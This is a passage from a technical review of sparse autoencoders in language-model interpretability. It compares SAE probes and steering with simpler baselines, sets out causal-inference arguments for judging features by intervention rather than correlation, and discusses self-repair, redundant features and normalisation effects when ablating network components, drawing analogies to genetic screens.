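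If researchers try many SAEs and report the best test score, SAEs can look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a "quiver of arrows" comparison. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

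SAE probes have little room to win under these conditions. Because the SAE computes its features from the activation, they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, and they probably lose some. But an SAE could still help when data are poor, by supplying ready-made concepts so that the probe has less to learn. The team therefore tried four harder settings:

| Setting | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
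|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts in another language, or with altered names, for example | Often worse than logistic regression |

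The living room feature helps explain the last result. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on English texts to 0.64 after the team translated them into French.

An earlier Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved how the baselines combined tokens by using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The share fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the apparent success came from a weak baseline.

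These results show that current SAEs add little to existing tools for detecting concepts that people can already label. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a model's true features, if it has any, might give a probe only a mild advantage. A high score can also mislead. One feature predicted with an AUC of 0.78 whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, but it was active on strings of numbers.

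Researchers have since used the same tasks to compare dictionaries with each other, which avoids the problem that features contain less information than activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a new kind of dictionary does about as well as the best SAEs when a probe is limited to one or five features. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts the 113 tasks into 60 families of related concepts and averages over families, so that several versions of one concept don't count as independent evidence. Its new SAE was no better than a standard one on this test.

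### AxBench

*AxBench* tests detection and steering for the same concepts. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from automated descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept. The training data had 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense, which a good detector should reject.

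In the steering test, the Gemma models responded to ordinary instructions while each method pushed them towards a concept. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

The methods differ in how they use the training examples. Difference in means takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting needs no access to activations. It detects a concept by asking a language model whether the concept is present, and steers by adding a written instruction.

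| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts alone | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE lagged behind the best method in detection mostly because the descriptions often didn't lead to suitable features that were in the dictionary. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, the SAE closed about nine tenths of the gap. Word counts also scored highly, which suggests that many of the texts were easy to tell apart by vocabulary, so the top scores may not mean much.

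However, choosing features by their labels didn't improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE. Agreement with labels and control over the output are different properties, so measuring one doesn't establish the other.

### Later steering results

Wu and colleagues steered with whichever feature matched a concept's description, and later studies found that better selection helps. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions. This raised average steering scores on all three models tested, with the largest gain on the smallest model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that how closely other directions crowd around a feature partly predicts how much steering it needs.

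Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made the largest improvement in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing automated descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as baseball. They matched each tag to features that were active mainly on posts with that tag, filtered out features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

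This comparison favors the SAE. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a dictionary has a good feature for every concept a user might want.

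Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score made only a modest difference, and features selected just for matching the tags still steered well. Agreement with labels may therefore be a better sign of influence on the output than *AxBench* suggests, at least when the labels are good and the match is close. It is still an indirect sign, and they had to steer with the features to find out whether those features influenced the output.

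### Known and unknown concepts

After these negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues think this pessimism is too broad. They point out that both benchmarks start from a concept already chosen. A user who knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or put the concept in a prompt. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is what researchers are trying to find. For example, researchers who ask what makes people read a headline might find that the answer is something as familiar as surprise, even though they couldn't have named it in advance.

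Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon make the same argument about clustering, and it is a good objection to treating label tests as a general measure of quality. A dictionary might have thousands of accurate features for concepts that no one has thought to label, and removing them all would barely change its scores on either benchmark.

Peng and colleagues' distinction between detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones fits results that were already public, and they acknowledge some positive results for known concepts. But poor performance at detecting known concepts isn't evidence that a method is good at finding unknown ones. They need evidence that the discoveries are true and that simpler methods would have missed them.

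Peng and colleagues say that people can check whether a discovery is true by testing the proposed concept against the headlines. This catches false proposals but doesn't reveal concepts that were never proposed. Suppose the feature for Italian items predicted readership, but its description wrongly referred to scientists' names. A researcher would then test whether headlines with scientists' names attract readers. The test would probably fail, and the researcher would never learn that Italian items predict readership. Wrong descriptions are therefore a problem for discovery too, and in some ways a worse one, because a user who doesn't know what to expect is less likely to notice the mistake. Labelling texts isn't enough to support claims about the network. Peng and colleagues give the example of a study in which a "rabbit" feature was active before a model wrote a line of verse ending in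 that word. The researchers intervened on the network to confirm that the model was planning its rhyme.

The evidence on whether SAEs outperform simpler methods is mixed. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs generated better hypotheses from text than topic models and prompting did. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to discover two dataset problems that no one had specified in advance, but they could reproduce both discoveries without SAEs.

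One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not. A feature for ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76 on it, partly because some of the labels were wrong. Many of the sentences on which the feature contradicted the labels really were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. But ordinary logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences.

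The other dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature active mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. When the team then ran a logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find both problems before they tried the baselines, so they already knew what to look for. They also concede that a probe gives only one direction per task, whereas an SAE can reveal several features that distinguish the same two groups of texts.

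## What ablation and steering measure that correlation cannot

A feature can be active exactly when a concept is present and still have no effect on the network's output. Labels and readability scores can't reveal this, because they only compare the network's activity on different inputs. Ablation and steering compare two runs on the same input, one with the feature changed and one without, a comparison that researchers in most sciences can't make.

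### The outcome nobody sees

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives a well-known account of what those sciences lack. He considers a unit u, such as a school pupil, that could receive either a treatment t or a control c. If Y(u, t) is the outcome under the treatment and Y(u, c) the outcome under the control, the effect on this unit is

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that no one can observe the outcomes of both a treatment and its alternative for the same unit. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the old one, so the difference between the test scores the pupil would get under each remains unknown.

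Holland describes two ways around the problem. The "scientific solution" is to assume that certain things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. This requires that the response to the control doesn't depend on when one tries it, and that trying it doesn't change the unit. In the "statistical solution", researchers give the treatment to some units at random and the control to others, then estimate the average effect instead of the effect on any one unit. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the particular unit someone cares about.

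For a language model, the unit is the network together with one input. Let H be the activations on that input and F(H) some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let Δ be the change that an ablation or a steering step makes to the activations. The effect on this input is

F(H + Δ) − F(H)

and the experimenter computes both terms. Strictly speaking, this is still Holland's scientific solution, but its assumptions are unusually safe. The weights don't change between the two runs and the first run leaves nothing behind that could affect the second. Anyone who doubts this can run the unedited input again.

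Holland also stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, and the same is true of features. In the toy example from the first section, feature 3 has an activation of 2.0. Ablating it to zero removes two units of its direction, but if its average activation were 1.5, ablating it to the average would remove only half a unit. The two ablations measure different effects, so "the effect of the feature" means little without a reference value.

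### Why a CRISPR screen measures averages

In a CRISPR screen, each cell receives a guide, a short piece of RNA that directs a cutting enzyme to one gene. The cell usually repairs the cut badly enough to disable the gene, but sometimes the gene still works. A guide can also lead the enzyme to a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere, and the cell may then grow differently because it has lost some other gene. Screens usually include several guides per gene, since different guides are unlikely to share a wrong target.

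Even if a guide cuts a gene perfectly in one cell, no one can see how that same cell would have grown with the gene intact. Researchers compare it with other cells, so they estimate an average effect across all the cells that received the guide, including those in which editing failed. Suppose losing a gene increases growth by 50%, but only 80% of the cells with the guide lose it. The measured increase would be about 40%. If losing the gene helped half of the cells and harmed the other half equally, the screen might show no effect.

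A researcher who uses an SAE to edit a network's activations knows the exact change, Δ, and knows that it took effect on every input. Researchers usually average the effect over many prompts, but they can still examine it on each one. The effect can be hard to interpret, however, because the edited activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces, and other parts of the network may compensate for a missing feature.

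### Intervention attribution

Running a separate ablation for every feature on every prompt takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore often look for relevant features by correlation and then use the ones they find for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether this is justified. They compare the correlations with a quantity they call intervention attribution:

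α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) gives, for each number in the activations, how quickly the output changes as that number increases. The dot multiplies each number in Δ by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the results. E is the average over prompts. In the toy example, ablating feature 3 changes the activation by −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6). If the gradient were (0.5, −1), the predicted change in the output would be −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0.

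This is a first-order estimate, so it treats the output as if it changed linearly from its current value. It takes little compute because one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, gives ∇F(H) for a prompt, and the same gradient works for every feature in the dictionary.

Steering adds the same Δ on every prompt, a fixed multiple of the feature's direction at the final token, whereas the Δ for ablation varies because it removes whatever the feature contributed at each token. Guo and colleagues do not change the first token and, like the procedure in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, keep the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

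### What correlations leave open

Their first result is that observational evidence generally doesn't determine the attribution. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 2 and 6. The output could be F(x) = 2x₁ or F(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂, since x₂ is zero both times. Every correlation, probe or statistical test on these prompts would give the same result for either function. But adding one unit to x₂ has no effect on the first function and raises the second by 5. Any other coefficient in place of the 5, including a negative one, would fit the two prompts equally well.

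The general proof works in the same way. Let V contain every direction in which the observed activations differ from one another. Take a vector ζ at right angles to all of V and any observed activation x₀, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀)

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so F_ζ and F are indistinguishable there. But the attribution under F_ζ is α(Δ) + ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, ζ can be chosen to give any attribution, so observational evidence can't determine the size or sign of the effect.

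This argument assumes the network could respond to unseen directions in any linear way. Someone with good reason to rule out most of those responses could infer more from the same data. Assuming the network responds smoothly isn't enough, because adding a linear function leaves the output just as smooth.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V. The figure is this high largely because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so V had no more than ten dimensions, while each token's activation had between 768 and 4,096. More varied prompts would give a larger V. Since the network is available, researchers can also find out how it responds to a new direction. They can calculate the response from the gradient for small edits, or rerun the network for edits of any size.

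### Three sources of the gap

A correlation has no units of output, so it can't be compared with an effect until something turns it into a prediction. Guo and colleagues use a linear probe for this. The probe fits a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score, which is how far the final token's activation extends along the feature's direction. If the slope of the line is β and an edit raises the score by one, the probe implies that the output will change by β. They call the implied change ρ and prove that

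ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The omitted-variable term, c, is the easiest to understand. Suppose that every activation has the form (X, X) and that the output is the second number, F(x) = x₂. A probe on the first number has a slope of 1, because the output rises by 1 whenever that number does. Steering adds 1 to the first number only, which gives (X + 1, X). The output is still X, so the intervention has an effect of 0 instead of the change of 1 that the probe predicts.

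The mistake arises because the first number never rises alone in the data. The probe's slope describes a move along (1, 1), while the edit is a move along (1, 0). The dot product of the difference, (0, 1), and the gradient, also (0, 1), is c = 1, which is the whole gap. Features for jazz and for music could easily cause the same mistake, because they tend to be active together even if the output depends on only one of them.

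The Stein residual, s, is the difference between a slope across prompts and the slope at each prompt. If the activation x is either −1 or 1 and the output is x³, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The edit-gradient covariance, e, is zero for steering but matters for ablation. Ablation makes the largest edits on the prompts that activate the feature most. If the network is also most sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient understates the effect. In the experiments, this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the features, depending on the model.

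Guo and colleagues give one small example for each term. The last column here adds the effect that one gets by actually making the edit and averaging:

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe (ρ) | Attribution (α) | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The attribution is right only in the second example, where the output is linear. In the third, it is twice as large as it should be, and the probe happens to be exactly right. The theorem explains why the two predictions differ, but one has to intervene on real networks to find out which is closer to the truth when the output is nonlinear.

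### The experiment on four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving the last letter of a word, adding numbers and working out who received an object in a sentence. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. They measured output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task.

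They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Otherwise, a probe would mostly have picked up differences between answers and lengths. They selected features with FDFI, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to predicting the output. FDFI tries to allow for the overlap between features, but it is still purely observational.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
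|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of feature and task | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations with the right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error for ablations, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error for ablations, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

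Probe coefficients were typically more than twenty times as large as the attribution. Estimates from small groups are noisy, and noise alone could produce oversized coefficients. To check, the team ran simulations in which each true coefficient equalled the attribution and the estimates differed from it only through noise. In all 20,000 simulations, for every model, the median ratio of attribution to coefficient was higher than the observed ratio, so noise doesn't explain the gap in size.

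The probe's 17% sign accuracy is low partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. A score below the 50% expected from guessing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe usually predicts the wrong direction. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the ablation removes the feature from earlier tokens. It missed the ablation in this way for 39% of the pairs on GPT-2, 45% on Gemma-2-2B and 53% on Gemma-2-9B, but only 9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

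The team also tried probes that average over all the tokens of the prompt, which is a fairer comparison. These rarely predicted zero, but they still overstated the attribution several times, and their sign differed from the attribution's for 16% to 54% of the pairs, depending on the model and the type of average. Probes that use the whole prompt are therefore better than the table suggests, but they still predict the effect of an ablation poorly.

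Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for the task and ranked feature 102779 first, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only about a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

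The same 23rd feature had much less influence on other prompts. Ablating it raised the probability of "Arabic" by 0.014 on a prompt about Lebanon and of "Italian" by 0.007 on a prompt about Italy. A cell screen would give one average for cases like these. However, the example is weak evidence against FDFI because the team chose it after seeing the overall results. Their selection rule required attribution to have done better than FDFI on the task, and only one combination of model and task qualified.

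### How far the gradient holds

In one of the steering tests, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was for all 380 pairs of feature and task, and it was usually within 0.1% of that effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and any correctly computed gradient has to match the effect of a small enough step. The ablation results are better evidence, because ablation is an edit that people use in practice.

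Guo and colleagues then steered harder, by amounts based on each feature's highest activation in the test prompts. They count an attribution as broken down if it differs from the measured effect by more than half the attribution's size. When they added one maximum activation, attribution broke down for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it broke down for 65% to 74% of them. Breakdown was somewhat less common for features chosen for their large probe coefficients, at 39% to 60%.

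Practical steering is often in this range or beyond it. Templeton and colleagues, for example, clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest activation. An attribution computed at the unedited activation is weak evidence about the effect of an intervention that strong.

The same decline appears when attribution is used to pick the best feature for steering. At least two features were selected in 28 combinations of model and task. The table shows in how many of these each ranking's top feature was the one with the largest measured response per unit of steering. Picking at random would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

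| Steering strength | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's score | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| One maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five maximum activations | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Neither observational ranking did meaningfully better than chance. The attribution had an advantage because the team computed it on the same prompts they used to measure the responses, but at five maximum activations even that didn't help much.

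### Responding to a concept and producing it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that the features that respond most clearly to a concept are mostly different from the features that produce it, and it uses separate input and output scores to distinguish the two roles. Correlation alone therefore can't reliably identify the features that produce a concept.

Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among these 20. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest and calculate

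(1 − r/N)p

where r is the token's rank among all N tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity when they amplify the feature.

They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Across all layers, few features scored highly on both.

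A feature in layer 8 of one model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Weak steering with it produced a sentence about a woman in the distance, and moderate steering produced one about a teacher. The researchers counted neither as an effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Searching for features by their activations would easily have found the "primary" feature but could have missed the "hair" feature.

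The output score is interventional rather than observational, because it comes from changing the feature and running the model. It uses a quick, small intervention to predict the result of a longer one. Part of its success follows from the researchers' own measure of steering, which counts how often the generated text contains the same 20 tokens. *AxBench* is a more independent test because it rates the text by other criteria. On that test, the researchers report scores two to three times those that Wu and colleagues found for SAEs. But their rerun without filtering already scored higher than the original, and at one of the two layers this accounts for most of the gain (0.140 originally, 0.387 in the rerun and 0.470 with the filter).

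### Ranking hits by association

SAE users who rank features by correlation and then steer with the top few are using the method of an association study. Geneticists rely on that method because they can't swap variants in people, but SAE users could run the equivalent of a genetic screen.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features with the highest statistical scores were consistently not the best choice. One reason may be feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several features. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so a strict cut-off can leave out useful ones. The probe's direction is itself observational, yet it led to features that worked, so association can still help in choosing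 features.

Guo and colleagues compared six ways of choosing up to ten features to ablate. They measured the average change in the answer's log-probability on prompts not used to form the attribution sets. The averages below are derived from the differences they report and cover 28 combinations of model and task.

| How they chose the set | Average effect of ablation (standard deviations) | Cases in which the attribution set had a larger effect |
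|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

Sets with high probe coefficients, a measure of simple association, had almost no effect, partly because many of their features were rarely active on the new prompts. The FDFI sets, however, had larger effects than the attribution sets on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference between the two methods could be due to the choice of tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that attribution is better than every observational method. The largest effect also isn't always the most useful, since someone who wants to correct one behaviour may prefer a feature that changes little else.

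The standard used in genetic screens, ranking hits by the effect of intervening, also applies to claims about what an SAE feature does inside the network. Association is still a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, and it is the right measure when the SAE serves only to describe a collection of texts. Limited compute is no longer a good reason to rely on association alone. Ablating each of the 16,384 features in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary separately on 1,755 prompts could take up to 29 million runs, but 1,755 backward passes give a first-order estimate of all the effects. Researchers can then ablate or steer with the most promising features directly, at the strength they intend to use.

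## Where ablation and steering mislead

Ablating a feature may not change the output even if the network normally relies on that feature, because the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. Steering can mislead in the opposite way, by changing the output for reasons that have little to do with what the feature represents. Geneticists have long known of similar problems. They have disabled genes that looked important and found that the organism still grew normally, and they have seen cells sicken from the editing procedure rather than the loss of a gene.

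### Redundant features

Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), the larger of two feature activations, and both are 1. Ablating only a leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, and ablating only b does the same. Ablating both reduces the output to 0. Someone who tested each feature separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

The gradient from the previous section doesn't solve this. The formula a + b − ab equals max(a, b) when each feature is 0 or 1, and it has a gradient everywhere. That gradient is (1 − b, 1 − a), which is (0, 0) when both features are 1. Intervention attribution would therefore rank both features last and predict that ablating both has no effect.

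Joint ablation reveals the redundancy, and it can also distinguish it from other arrangements. Here is how far the output falls when a = b = 1:

| Output | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If ablating two features together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, each feature probably compensates when the other is removed. If the joint effect is smaller than the sum, the same step may require both features, so ablating either one already causes most of the joint effect.

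SAEs can create redundancy of their own by splitting one direction among several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. In standard SAEs, about 26% of the ten most dominant features belonged to such a pair. The paper describes pairs whose features are active in different contexts. For example, one feature might represent colour in some sentences and the other in different sentences, so ablating one would remove colour from only some of the inputs.

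### Self-repair in language models

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the activation. The model turns the final activation into logits, the scores that determine each token's probability. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a logit, excluding its influence on later components.

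McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later components often make up for a missing one. They replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. Across 1,209 factual prompts, a later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so training for robustness to missing parts can't explain the effect.

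*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended work on self-repair to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to a single ablation.

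In a well-studied task, GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On average, it scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer, and this lead fell by only 0.28. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, as in the max(a, b) row of the table.

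Self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) studied the same kind of sentence in six models trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. On this task, at least, an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence that a component is unimportant in a small model than in a large one.

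Part of the difference comes from attention heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. When the signal for "Mary" weakens, these heads suppress it less. They reduced the right answer's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so weaker suppression could restore more of the lead in the smallest model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair works like this, with no component switching on in response to damage. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false and identified one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons step by step and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range of the signal, the contribution of a part r was close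 to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A part's contribution to the verdict is own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal, "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is −2 and own is zero, the part opposes the verdict by 2 when λ is 1, contributes nothing when λ is 0, and supports the verdict by 2 when λ is −1. An experimenter who measured the part only before and after an ablation could easily mistake this change for a backup becoming active. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. But the team tested only one kind of task and chose parts whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

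A single ablation understates a feature's role on either account, so someone who wants to know whether the feature matters doesn't need to settle this dispute. These experiments removed heads, layers and neurons instead of SAE features, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the same effect. They probably do, because ablating a feature changes the same activation that later heads and MLPs take as input.

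### Gene duplicates and double knockouts

Genomes contain many duplicate genes, which arose when a stretch of DNA was copied, and the copies often still do overlapping jobs. In yeast, losing a gene is less likely to be harmful if the gene has a close duplicate. Cells can also respond to a disabled gene by making more of the products of related genes, which is called genetic compensation. In zebrafish, for example, permanently disabling a gene has sometimes had much milder effects than temporarily blocking its product. (Side effects of the blocking method explain some of these cases.)

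Researchers therefore built screens that disable two genes in the same cell and compare the result with what they would expect if the genes acted independently. If cells grow at 80% of the normal rate without gene A and at 90% without gene B, researchers would usually expect cells without both to grow at 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If those cells grow at only 30%, each gene probably compensates for the loss of the other. A pair is called synthetic lethal if cells survive losing either gene but not both. For features, the equivalent of multiplying growth rates is adding effects on log-probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

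The analogy with genetics is good here, and the remedy carries over: Gong and colleagues' method is essentially a double-knockout screen. They remove a known set of components, ablate each remaining component in turn, and rank the components by how much the first removal increased their effects. In GPT-2 small, this separated the eight known backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, while the best standard attribution score computed on the intact model reached 0.67. Looking for heads that are active together did nearly as well, at 0.93, but removing the heads it picked reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely than removing those picked by the double knockout. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built from those three can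 always tell them apart.

To check whether general damage caused this result, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that disrupted the model about as much as the real set. Removing these sets identified the backups with an AUC of 0.40, no better than guessing.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations of SAE features in a network trained on single-cell data. In each of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, ablating both had less effect than the sum of the single effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy, but it is closer to the min(a, b) row of the table than to max(a, b). The features overlap, but these pairs give no sign that either feature takes over when the other is missing. Geneticists often see the same pattern when they disable two genes in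 one pathway.

Experimenters on networks can also stop the compensation. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads again, but this time they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, and the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. Geneticists generally can't hold the activity of other genes at the level it would have had without the knockout.

### Unnatural activations

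Setting an activation to zero sounds like removing its information, but a network may never produce a zero there. Ahmad and colleagues describe this with the same λ, which they calculate from a pair of matching prompts, one true and one false. Let m be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations, and let D be its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives

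λ = 2(m − v) / D

The unedited value always has λ = 1, and the value from the other prompt has λ = −1. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then the midpoint m is 2 and the difference D is −2 for the true statement. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which pushes the signal well past its value for the false statement. If the two activations were 2.1 and 1.9, setting the neuron to zero would give λ = −20. Replacing the activation with a mean value avoids much of this problem on average, but not for every pair.

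Large edits can also act through normalisation, a step in which the model divides the activation by a number that reflects its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If the divisor changes from S to S′, Rushing and Nanda show that, with no other response from the network, the change in a token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

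Suppose the original logit is 10 and the ablated head contributed 0.1. Removing the head leaves 9.9, which normalisation multiplies by S/S′. If that ratio is 1.02, the logit rises by about 0.1 even though the head was helping. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation increased this amplification every time. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text did so 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it in their experiments.

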